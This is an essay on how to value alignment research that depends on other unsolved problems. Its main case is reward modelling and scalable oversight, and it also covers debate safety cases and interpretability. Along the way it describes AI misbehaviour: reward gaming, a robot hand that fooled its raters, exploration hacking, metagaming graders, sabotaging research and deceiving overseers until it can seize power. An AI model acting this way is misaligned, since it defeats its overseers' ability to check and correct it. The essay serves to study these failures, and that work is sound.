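# Valuing alignment research whose payoff depends on another unsolved problem

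## What it means for alignment research to depend on another problem

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it produces methods that are fully useful only if someone also solves a second problem. The standard example is the reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score an AI's behaviour. Developers then use those scores to train the AI. A reward model cannot be much better than the judgements it learns from, so its use on very capable AI depends on people being able to judge what such AI does. Research on that second problem is called scalable oversight. Anyone who builds or funds reward models for very capable AI is therefore also relying on scalable oversight to succeed.

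### How reward models work, and where they fail

An Atari game keeps score, so a developer can train an AI to play it by reinforcement learning, letting the AI act and rewarding it for points until it plays well. Tasks like answering emails or running a business have no built-in score. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose a way to train AI on such tasks in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The objective exists only in the user's intentions, so the score has to come from the user. People give feedback on the AI's behaviour, a reward model learns to predict that feedback, and the reward model then supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning.

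This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model comes from people's judgements. Raters can judge how helpful a given answer is even though nobody can formally define "helpful", and their judgements are enough to train on. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), all the leading labs use RLHF.

The method assumes, as Leike and colleagues state openly, that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. A diner, for example, can tell good cooking from bad without being able to cook. Where this holds, an AI can become better at the task than the people who rate its work. If judging is also too hard, the AI has no reliable ratings to learn from.

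A homeowner whose house has just been rewired can check that the lights work, but cannot tell by looking at the wall whether a joint behind the plaster will overheat in five years. A reward model trained on ratings from a thousand such homeowners would give high scores for working lights and straight sockets, and nothing in the training of an AI electrician on those scores would favour sound joints. Leike and colleagues list real cases of the same kind, including machine code, large corporate networks and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, and conclude that these tasks "cannot be solved with reward modeling by unaided humans".

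Training can also make a small flaw in a reward model matter a great deal, because reinforcement learning pushes the AI towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including its mistakes. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. Researchers can see this failure at once from the game score, but the homeowner has no such score to check.

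Errors in human judgement do this sort of damage when most raters share them. Random errors largely cancel out over many examples, so the reward model can end up more reliable than any single rater. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the human judge as fast becoming the weak link, because AI systems now produce longer and more complex outputs, and errors that people make under time pressure go straight into the training.

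### What scalable oversight would add

Scalable oversight means methods that let people, usually with AI help, judge work they could not judge unaided. In the example of the rewired house, the method is to use an inspector with the right instruments. Researchers have proposed several methods for AI, and Leike and colleagues' proposal, recursive reward modelling, is an example of how they are meant to work.

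Suppose a developer wants an AI to write a fantasy novel. Paying people to read and grade every draft would be slow and expensive, so the developer first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. People can judge these smaller jobs, so ordinary reward modelling works for them. A person then uses the assistants' reports to grade the novel, and those grades train the AI that writes it. That AI can in turn help people judge something harder. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants turn into larger ones as the process is repeated for harder tasks.

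Another proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges the point that decides the argument rather than the whole answer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) groups debate with other adversarial methods, which use competition to reveal information that a weaker judge may miss.

This work is unfinished. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a frontier lab using such a protocol in production. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point to two gaps in the proposals. Breaking a hard judgement into parts can leave some parts on which experts still disagree, and the existing protocols have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason, such as ten papers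 that rest on one assumption. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) mentions more modest help from improved training techniques that correct biased human feedback and give evaluators tools for detecting errors.

### The four payoffs

Here, A is the dependent work, meaning the research being valued, and B is the complementary problem, meaning the other unsolved problem. The payoff, or how well things go, is v(AB) if people solve both, v(A) if they solve only A, v(B) if they solve only B, and v(0) if they solve neither. The table gives these payoffs for a garden shed's padlock and key, then for reward modelling and scalable oversight.

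| Payoff | A is a padlock, B is its key | A is reward modelling, B is scalable oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| v(AB) | The shed is secure and its owner can get in | Training rewards good work even on tasks too hard for people to judge alone |
| v(A) | A padlock that nobody can open | Useful AI on tasks people can judge; on harder ones, training rewards what looks good |
| v(B) | A key with nothing to open | People can find the flaws in an AI's work but lack this way of training them out |
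| v(0) | An open shed | People can neither train AI on their judgements nor check its harder work |

The padlock and its key are valuable only together. The key alone achieves nothing, and neither does the padlock if it is left open. An owner who locks it without having a key can no longer use the shed, so for that owner v(A) is lower than v(0).

The column for reward modelling is harder to fill in, mostly because of v(A). RLHF already goes into products that people find useful, so v(A) is well above v(0) if usefulness today counts. But if the only thing that counts is how AI behaves once it is much more capable than its judges, v(A) may be close to v(0). Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to fear that it is below v(0). Training on human approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, so people could deploy a dangerous system believing that they had checked it.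 Two people can agree on every fact about RLHF and still fill in this row differently because they have different AI systems in mind, so it is best to settle which systems are meant first.

The stand-alone payoff, v(A) − v(0), is what solving A achieves if nobody ever solves B. It can be negative, as with the snapped padlock.

Scalable oversight is also useful on its own, since people who can find flaws in an AI's work can at least decline to act on it. But recursive reward modelling is built from reward models, so anyone who achieves scalable oversight that way will have solved much of A. The situation in the v(B) row may then never occur.

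### Complements, prerequisites and substitutes

A and B are complements if solving A adds more when B is also solved. In the table, this means v(AB) − v(B) is greater than v(A) − v(0). This definition follows *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994), an essay on why Japanese firms did so well after the Second World War. Milgrom and Roberts argue that the firms' practices supported one another, which would explain why companies elsewhere often gained little from copying one or two of them. They add that adopting only part of a better system can leave a firm worse off than before.

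Complementarity is symmetric, so if oversight raises the value of reward modelling, reward modelling raises the value of oversight by the same amount. Calling one of them "dependent work" therefore only indicates which one someone is considering funding.

A prerequisite is a stronger form of dependence. Yildiz (2024), in *Supermodular Games*, distinguishes complementary activities where doing one makes the other possible from those where it only makes the other more profitable. This distinction is awkward to apply to research, because people can often finish a piece of work long before it is useful. Here B is a strict prerequisite for A if solving A achieves nothing until somebody solves B, so that v(A) equals v(0). This definition concerns the payoff, so the work itself can be done in either order. The dependence may also run only one way, as with lamps, which are useless without electricity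 even though electricity has many other uses.

Reward models already help with work that people can judge, so by this test scalable oversight is not a strict prerequisite for reward modelling in general, though it may well be one for reward modelling of very capable AI.

A substitute for A or B is a different solution that would do the same job and so make the one it replaces less valuable. A good way of aligning AI without any reward model would make A less valuable. Another way to do the job of scalable oversight would make B less valuable, but it would let A pay off without B.

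One candidate of that second sort is generalisation, which Bowkis and colleagues name as the main alternative to scalable oversight. The idea is to train the AI on tasks that people can judge and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to tasks they can't. A 2024 talk by a former OpenAI researcher, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a test of this. The researchers used a small model in place of the human judge. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. The larger model outperformed the small one by a worthwhile margin on a range of language tasks, but only barely at judging AI answers, which is the task a reward model performs. The speaker took this as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but warned that a small model is only an analogy for a person.

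Generalisation may not remove the need for oversight either. Bowkis and colleagues point out that to rely on generalisation, researchers must either understand it well enough to predict it or be able to check the AI's performance on the hard task. Scalable oversight is one way to check this. Research on generalisation and research on scalable oversight can therefore be substitutes in one plan and complements in another.

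### The choices

A researcher or funder looking at dependent work has five options.

- Work on A now. This makes sense if A has a good stand-alone payoff, or if B will probably arrive in time and A would take too long to begin afterwards.
- Work on A and B together, which suits cases where progress on each shows what the other has to do, as when the assistants in recursive reward modelling are themselves products of reward modelling.
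- Wait, if news about B is likely soon and a late start on A would cost little.
- Avoid A, if A without B would leave things worse than neither and B looks unlikely.
- Move to B, if B is what holds up the payoff, few people are working on it, and the researcher's skills or the funder's money would be of use there.

There is no standard method for choosing among them. The usual practice is to rate research areas one at a time. The most systematic attempt at this is probably *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), in which 53 experts rated areas from a list of 105. For importance, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that resolving an area's core problems and putting the solutions to use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. For tractability, they used the same scale to rate how much they agreed that about $10 million over two years would bring significant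 progress. An area's "promise" was the product of its two average ratings.

That is a sensible way to get a first ranking, but experts have to answer both questions without being told what else has been solved. An expert who thinks reward modelling matters a lot with scalable oversight, and hardly at all without it, has to give one rating for both cases. Two experts who agree on all four payoffs could give different ratings because one is more hopeful about oversight.

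A ranking of alignment research areas may also change over time. *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (2016) treats products as combinations of components and calculates how useful each component is, on average, as the stock of other components grows. Letters, as components of words, kept the same order of usefulness as the stock grew, but some tools overtook others. If alignment methods are more like tools than letters, an area near the bottom of the ranking could belong near the top once somebody solves the problem it depends on.

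Tools for valuing this research better come from three sources. Decision theory covers how to act under uncertainty and how much it is worth to keep a choice open until more is known. Alignment researchers have argued for years about whether partial solutions help or mostly hasten the deployment of systems that nobody fully understands. Economists have studied research on technologies that are worth most in combination. Choi and Gerlach (2014), in *Selection Biases in Complementary R&D Projects*, find that firms crowd into the easier of two such technologies because a patent on either component lets its owner hold up a rival who develops the other. Patents do not drive most alignment research, so this mechanism may not carry over. Researchers could still favor the easier problem if a result on it earns them as much credit as a result on the harder one.

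## Reward modelling, developed before scalable oversight was solved

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind built the modern form of reward modelling in 2017, when nobody had a working method of scalable oversight. They did so even though some of them already expected that people would one day be unable to judge what AI systems did. Enough time has passed to see some of what such research can achieve before the problem it depends on is solved.

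### What researchers knew in 2017

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI full-time that year, had been writing about the idea since 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to train it to take actions that people rated highly. People, perhaps with AI help, would rate each action by how much they expected to like its consequences. He expected simple versions to run into two problems. People might find the consequences too hard to judge, and an AI might behave well during training and then turn on its overseers too quickly for them to correct it. He did not know whether these problems would become fatal before or after AI had transformed society, including alignment research.

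Most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to took no interest in either problem because they thought the whole strategy was impractical for more mundane reasons. An AI may need thousands of hours of practice to learn one game, and no laboratory would pay people to score all of it. Christiano considered a cheap demonstration in which a program replaced the human judge. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more convincing.

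### The 2017 experiment

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an AI's behaviour. For each pair, the person picked the better clip, called it a tie, or skipped the pair as impossible to compare.

The reward model gives every moment of behaviour a score. Adding up the scores over each clip gives two totals, R₁ and R₂, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

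exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

If the two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 50%. If the first clip is ahead by 1, the chance is about 73%, and if it is ahead by 3, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The researchers also assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time, because raters make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

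The AI trained on the reward model's scores. At the same time, people compared clips of the AI's latest behaviour, and the researchers used their answers to update the reward model. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the AI did. To measure the results, the researchers mostly used tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the AI.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
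| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the real score |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, better than ordinary training on the driving game Enduro, stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| A backflip, for which no score existed | 900, in under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |

The tasks with a hidden score each took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and the computing about $25. They concluded that efforts to reduce the feedback further were already reaching diminishing returns. Writing a reward function by hand didn't obviously save time. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *compendium of problems with rlhf*, quotes the researchers as saying they spent two hours writing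 their own reward function for the backflip and got a less elegant backflip.

Two of the failures are informative about B. On Qbert, when a program gave faultless comparisons, the AI eventually did almost as well as with ordinary training. With human judges it never beat the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Since the method was the same, the judging probably caused the difference. On Pong, the researchers tried collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The AI sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical rallies. This happened even when a program judged faultlessly, which means good judgement has to remain available throughout training.

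The experiment also solved part of what researchers then meant by scalable oversight. As Leike and colleagues describe it, the "scalable oversight problem" in a 2016 list of safety problems was how to train an AI when human feedback is sparse. The 2017 results were good progress on that problem but did little to solve the harder one that the term now covers, which is how to judge work that people can't judge unaided.

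### The 2018 agenda

Leike and colleagues took on that harder problem the following year. They proposed recursive reward modelling, a version of Christiano's iterated amplification. In iterated amplification, AI assistance extends what a human overseer can do, the next AI is trained under that stronger overseer, and the process repeats.

An analogy from computer science shows why this might work. A round trip that visits every city on a map exactly once can be extremely hard to find, but anyone can check a proposed one quickly. Ordinary reward modelling relies on tasks like this. Now suppose an AI designs a bridge, and a person has to check that no load within the legal limit will bring it down. The person can't try every load, but a second AI can search for the most dangerous one, so the person has to check only that case. Each further layer of assistance extends the method to more complicated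 claims, as long as people can still judge the last step correctly.

The assistants also have to cover everything that matters. If people use AI assistants to grade a novel and overlook one aspect of it, the AI that writes the novel may do anything with that aspect. Leike and colleagues hoped that one AI could propose how to divide up the grading and another could point out what was missing.

"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" presents its agenda as a list of questions whose answers would show whether reward modelling could scale, and warns against reading it as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out. The paper considers a method that stops working as AI improves to be only a stopgap. It calls reward gaming, in which an AI exploits mistakes in its reward model, "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling". It reproduces results from nine Atari games, where the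 learned reward tracked the real score well in some games, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. It also describes alternatives that others could pursue in parallel, including debate and imitation of human experts.

Proponents argued that work on reward modelling could start before anyone had solved oversight of very capable AI, because the experiments were ready to run. Researchers could keep using games with hidden scores to see how far a reward model had gone wrong.

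### Christiano's case for doing A first

Christiano still thinks his work on RLHF from 2017 to 2020 was justified, mainly because it's hard to work productively on difficult alignment problems before someone has implemented the basic solution. Telling machine learning researchers that RLHF would eventually fail in some exotic way was unpersuasive when nobody had built it and AI systems misbehaved in many mundane ways that it might fix. Much of the earlier alignment research also dealt with problems that RLHF would solve if it needed only a practical amount of feedback. Once researchers found out whether it did, they knew which of that work they could drop.

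He also argues that the harder methods use the same parts, because debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling all involve training an AI on judgements that are expensive to get. In 2017 nobody could do that at a useful scale, so nobody could have built the more ambitious versions.

Building A also tests the arguments about how it will fail. Christiano thinks people can make reasonable predictions about this from theory, but he also thinks the uncertainties are huge and the safety community has taken some weak arguments too seriously. With a working system, researchers can set up a weak overseer, see whether the AI learns to mislead it, and test remedies.

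Christiano's remaining reason is that engineering builds practical skill. He thinks a research community that avoided it would be bad at judging which alignment proposals were feasible and at carrying them out. He disagrees here with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, who often dismisses such proposals as too complicated to work. Christiano replies that some are not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters, and that people get complicated systems to work by taking small steps and seeing what happens.

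Christiano intended to have RLHF working on language models in the first half of 2018 and a first prototype of amplification at the end of that year. By his own account, both timelines were about 2.5 times too optimistic. A prototype in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. A larger team under Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, finished the first language-model project in 2019. Christiano was also off by about two orders of magnitude on how large language models would have to be for debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways. He had expected this at about the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models.

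That second error matters more for the decision. Christiano believes somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later, so the benefit of doing it early was a head start on whatever came next. But if the next methods needed far larger models, researchers couldn't use much of that head start. He thinks the most convincing argument against the impact of the early work is that people could have waited for others to build RLHF and, in the meantime, studied approaches that worked on smaller models.

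### Doubts about the first step

These reasons mostly assume that some improved version of the approach will work on very capable AI. If training on judgements can't align such systems, however much help the judges get, then RLHF was not a first step towards aligning them. Christiano accepts that this would be a powerful objection, because most of the benefits he claims would not be real, but he doubts the premise. Almost all the arguments he has heard for it apply only once AI is beyond human level, and it isn't clear how far beyond. He also thinks existing arguments make it plausible that AI will learn to deceive its overseers despite simple countermeasures, but don't justify being 90% confident of this rather than 50%.

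Some of the benefits would remain even if he were wrong. Engineers who have learned to make a difficult training method work could apply that skill to a very different one. An experiment that revealed a fatal flaw would be useful because people would then know to stop. The shared parts, however, would be worth almost nothing, because there would be no successful debate or recursive reward modelling to use them in. A funder who gives the approach a one-in-five chance of success should therefore discount the shared parts heavily and the engineering skill only a little.

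Another doubt is whether progress on RLHF counts as progress on alignment. Christiano himself says it doesn't automatically, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He favours work on answers that people can't easily judge, on very rare but serious failures, and on cases where an AI seems to know something it isn't telling its users. Halving the number of ratings needed to make a chatbot polite would be progress on RLHF, but it wouldn't help anyone judge a proof they can't follow, except perhaps by freeing money for slower and more expert raters. Some critics think RLHF research did net harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up its development, which Christiano disputes.

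### Which limits come from human judgement

By 2023 RLHF was a standard part of training chatbots, and researchers had a long list of its problems. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sorted these problems by where they arise. They called a problem tractable if a better version of RLHF could address it, and fundamental if addressing it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft, but it gives a rough idea of how much scalable oversight could fix.

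| Where the problem arises | Fundamental | Tractable | An example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback | 4 | 6 | People can't judge difficult tasks well |
| The reward model | 4 | 1 | It learns the wrong lesson from correct judgements |
| The AI trained on it | 2 | 4 | It pursues the wrong goal in new situations |
| Training both together | 0 | 2 | Errors build up as each shapes the other |

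Scalable oversight directly addresses only two of the ten fundamental problems, which are that people judge hard tasks badly and that an AI can mislead them. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people had unlimited time to check AI-written summaries and still missed more than half of the critical errors. They also describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight to the object, where it appeared to be reaching for the object. This problem is easier to fix than the missed errors, since a second camera would probably be enough.

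The other two fundamental problems with feedback concern its cost and its form. A comparison, for example, records which option a rater preferred but not by how much. Suppose one kind of action always looks worth 1 to a rater, while another looks worth 10 in 40% of cases and 0 in the rest. The second kind is worth 4 on average by the rater's own scores, but it loses 60% of comparisons with the first.

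Better judges help less with the problems further down the table. If confident answers are usually correct, a reward model trained on accurate ratings can learn to reward confidence. In the studies that Casper and colleagues collected, raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time, and a single reward model tends to reflect the majority's view. Even with perfectly correct rewards, an AI can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it was trained on. And perfect feedback on everything an AI has done so far might not prevent the problem that Christiano worried about in 2017, in which the AI behaves well until it has a chance to seize power.

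For very capable AI, hard-to-judge tasks could easily matter more than the other nine fundamental problems put together. But the other nine still affect what v(AB), the payoff when people solve both A and B, should mean. If "solving A" means having reward models like those of 2023, then adding perfect oversight would leave most of these problems unaddressed, and v(AB) is lower than it first appears. If it means having reward models that stay accurate under heavy optimisation and AI systems that reliably learn the intended goal from them, v(AB) can be very high, but then A is a much harder problem than the one researchers made quick progress on in 2017.

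### How laboratories use it in 2026

Leading models are still trained partly on human preferences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company trains its models towards the values in a written constitution, and crowd workers help through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers a somewhat older model, lists human-preference data alongside instruction examples and data for reinforcement learning. Neither document gives proportions, so it's hard to know how much of a current model's behaviour comes from people's ratings.

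Much of the rest comes from rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a program passes its tests. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's course describes preferences as what developers use when no answer is correct, such as when judging which of two poems is better. Checkable rewards can replace human judgement wherever a good test exists. They don't help with the homeowner's hidden wiring, where the answer is right or wrong but nobody has a test that will show which in time.

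Tests can have loopholes too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on what it calls verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. Anthropic also checked for this reasoning when reviewing its models' training. An AI that works out what its grader rewards can learn to satisfy the grader instead of the user, whether the grader is a person, a reward model or code. Training therefore still depends on good judgement, though some of that judgement must now come from the people who write the tests.

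### Three kinds of payoff

The most visible payoff from reward modelling was its immediate usefulness, which is part of the stand-alone payoff, v(A) − v(0). This is also the easiest payoff to overcount, because companies had commercial reasons to develop RLHF, so early alignment researchers can take credit mainly for making it arrive sooner.

Another payoff was information about B. Once the 2017 experiment had shown that human feedback was affordable, the quality of the judgements became a more pressing question than their price. On Qbert, human judges fell short where a perfect judge did not, which was a small early example of the problem. Later work on summaries measured how much people missed. A failed experiment can provide this kind of information as easily as a successful one, but the information pays off only if someone acts on it. A $1 million experiment is an excellent investment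 if it shows that a plan for B can't work and a funder cancels a $20 million programme as a result. If the funder would have gone ahead regardless, the information was worth nothing to that decision.

Work on A can make B easier, and this is the benefit that a simple calculation is most likely to miss. Suppose that solving both problems is worth 100 and solving only one is worth nothing. If B has a 30% chance of being solved in time, solving A is worth 30. If the software, training methods and experience from A raise B's chance to 36%, solving A is worth 36, although the four payoffs are the same. Treating B's chance as fixed would therefore undervalue A by a sixth.

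Reward modelling probably had some effect of this kind, but its size depends on two things that were uncertain in 2017. One was timing, since the parts were ready years before language models were good enough to make much use of them. The other was the form that a solution to scalable oversight would take. Someone who learned to check an AI by reading its reasoning directly from its internal workings might need no learned reward, and would have benefited very little from the work on RLHF.

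## Listing what a piece of research depends on

Reward modelling's dependence on scalable oversight was easy to see because the people who built reward models pointed it out. Most dependencies are less obvious, and a piece of research usually has several. An evaluator can find them by writing out how the research is supposed to lead to a good outcome and looking for the steps that nobody yet knows how to take.

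### The procedure

Suppose a team wants funding to build an AI lie detector, a tool that examines a model's internal workings and flags when the model is deceiving its users. The project would belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems.

The list starts with the final outcome, which should describe the world rather than the tool. For a team building a deception detector, "Companies don't release AI that deceives people about important things" is a better outcome than "The detector is right 95% of the time", because an accurate detector can go unused. The team then writes the argument that leads from a working detector to that outcome, marks every step that is still unsolved, and imagines for each one that nobody ever solves it.

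| Unsolved step | If nobody ever solves it | The step is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The detector still works on much more capable models | It misses lies in the systems that matter most | Strictly needed |
| Somebody runs it before release | Nobody hears the alarm | Strictly needed |
| The company runs it voluntarily | A government evaluator could run it | Replaceable |
| An alarm stops the release | The deceptive model goes out anyway | Strictly needed |
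| Engineers can remove the cause of the deception | The company can still hold the model back, at a cost | Helpful |

Each of these steps is a candidate for B. The labels hold only for this argument and this outcome. If the team only wanted to help other researchers study deception in today's models, it would need none of the steps in the table.

### Testing for complements

The four payoffs show how A interacts with any B on the list. The two are complements if

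v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(0) > 0

This is the earlier definition with everything moved to one side. If the result is negative, A and B are substitutes. If it is zero, each adds the same amount whether or not anyone solves the other. Here are two invented examples.

| A and B | v(0) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lie detector and a way of repairing deceptive models | 20 | 30 | 25 | 70 | +35 |
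| Two lie detectors | 0 | 50 | 50 | 75 | −25 |

The lie detector adds 10 on its own and 45 once engineers can repair what it finds, so the pair passes. The detector has some value without repair, so a pair can pass even when B isn't strictly required.

The payoff of the two detectors is the percentage of lies they catch. Each catches half of all lies, independently of the other, so together they catch 75%. Either detector adds 50 percentage points on its own but only 25 when the other is already in use, so the pair fails the test.

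But the result can change with the outcome. Suppose a regulator allows a release only if the company can catch at least 70% of lies, and the payoff is 1 if the release is approved and 0 otherwise. Neither detector is enough alone, but both together are, so the sum is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 and the same two detectors are now complements. A team that hasn't chosen an outcome therefore can't know whether a rival project makes its own work more or less valuable.

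### A worked list: the safety case for debate

Every scalable oversight method has its own dependencies. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) lists those of debate with unusual care. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting.

In debate, one AI gives an answer and another attacks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that writes a large change to a company's software. The reviewing AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding AI defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which calls a library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the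 library. A person can check the version quickly without understanding the rest of the code. Training rewards the winner, and researchers hope that over many debates both AIs learn that honesty wins.

Buhl and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. It works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The agent could sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The argument that it won't do this rests on four claims.

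| Claim | What it needs | Position in May 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI has learned to debate well | Proof that good play is affordable, training that settles down, and evidence that the debaters aren't holding back | No reliable way to show that they aren't holding back |
| Debate rewards correct answers | A defence against false arguments that nobody can refute, conclusions that survive small errors, and accurate judges | A promising protocol, not yet published; the rest open |
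| The AI stays honest in use | Continued training, with debates about its answers and actions | Fairly straightforward if single errors do little harm; unsolved otherwise |
| Occasional errors can't cause a disaster | Isolation, resets, repeated checks of the final paper, and sabotage that takes many bad actions | Plausible for this setting, with the detailed analysis still to do |

A debater is exploration hacking if it holds back by avoiding certain strategies during training so that training can't reinforce them. For example, it might never try a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues offer several ideas for ruling this out but call it a major gap. This problem and the problem of making the game reward the right thing are complements. Buhl and colleagues note that exploring more under a bad reward needn't lead to better answers, so evidence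 against exploration hacking is much more useful if the reward is right.

Nobody can directly check the hardest answers, so Buhl and colleagues argue indirectly that debate rewards correct ones. They imagine an exhaustive debate, in which the debaters make every possible argument and a judge rules on every line. They need to show that a short debate gives nearly the same answer as the exhaustive one, and that the exhaustive one is usually right. Even an exhaustive debate could go wrong if the judges share a bias. It could also miss truths that people know from experience but can't defend step by step, such as which experiment is worth trying next.

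*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the forum version of a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists four things that together give the AI the right reward in training: debate, a guarantee against exploration hacking, a solution to irrefutable false arguments, and good human input. Debate research is A here, and the other three are Bs.

### What later work has changed

The most progress has been on what researchers call obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw neither debater can find, though both may know it exists. For example, a quick test shows that a huge product of two primes isn't itself prime, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. A dishonest debater can claim that the number is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that each range contains no factor. At least one of the claims about ranges is false,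 but the honest debater has no practical way of telling which.

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues were waiting for, the honest debater no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and after enough rounds a person judges what is left.

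Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can find it. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still say the whole answer is wrong. If the prover picks one at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 10 points nine times out of ten and loses 90 points the other time, for an average of zero. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can do about this well against any dishonest prover without much more computing power than the prover has. But the computing power it needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims per step. One factor in their bound is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

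An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable. This means, roughly, that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 studies support it, and the prover claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so checking one at random exposes an error about a quarter of the time, and ρ is about 4. If the prover claims only 50 supporting studies, one mistake could overturn the conclusion, and a checker might have to go through all 50 to find it.

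*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The second debater either wins by showing that the first debater's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to pursue. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, over three levels, a full check would cover 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4 at every level, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false answer, and about 190 debates expose it with 95% probability. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy on every question, whereas the earlier proof covers dishonest provers only on average.

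Buhl and colleagues hoped that a better protocol might not need stability. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it treats human judgement as a black box, using only people's answers and not how they reach them. Anyone who wants to remove stability from the list now has to find structure in human judgement that a protocol can use, which is a different research project from designing another debate protocol.

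The other items have changed less. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that exploration hacking is a possible failure in training sufficiently capable models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most of the good experimental results for debate come from judges who weren't allowed to see the reference material. Such a judge may only need the debaters to pass on facts, while the judge in the safety case has to follow reasoning that is too hard to do alone. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that the theory has concentrated on certifying answers and should put learning at its centre. Learning matters because a protocol in which honesty is the winning strategy is little use if training never finds that strategy.

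### A critic's list

Researchers are likely to be too lenient when they list what their own work depends on. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger, did this for other people's work, checking about a dozen plans against one problem he calls the sharp left turn. He expects that AI will at some point quite suddenly become capable in many new areas, and that the good behaviour it learned in training will not carry over.

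Soares thinks interpretability could solve this problem only if three things were true. The tools would have to keep working on fairly difficult concepts inside an AI that had already made the jump. The AI's design would have to make it unusually easy to aim at a goal people choose. And the tools would have to let people understand the AI deeply enough to aim it. He doubts all three. He expects interpretability to serve as a "force-multiplier that awaits some other plan for addressing the hard problems", but strongly supports more work on it. In terms of the four payoffs, he thinks v(A) is a little above v(0), and v(AB) is far above both if B is a way of aiming very capable AI.

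Soares is more critical of plans that he thinks assume the hard part away. One is eliciting latent knowledge, which would train a second system to report what the first one knows, so that developers could catch and correct bad intentions early. Soares replies that the second system may stop understanding the first just when the first's abilities jump, and that the plan rests on an unstated assumption that AI gains its abilities through slow, steady training. He makes a similar point about training AI to be truthful, arguing that anyone who knew how to keep a very capable AI aimed at the truth would already know how to keep it aimed at anything. By his count, at least nine approaches either assume the key problem away or rely on avoiding it.

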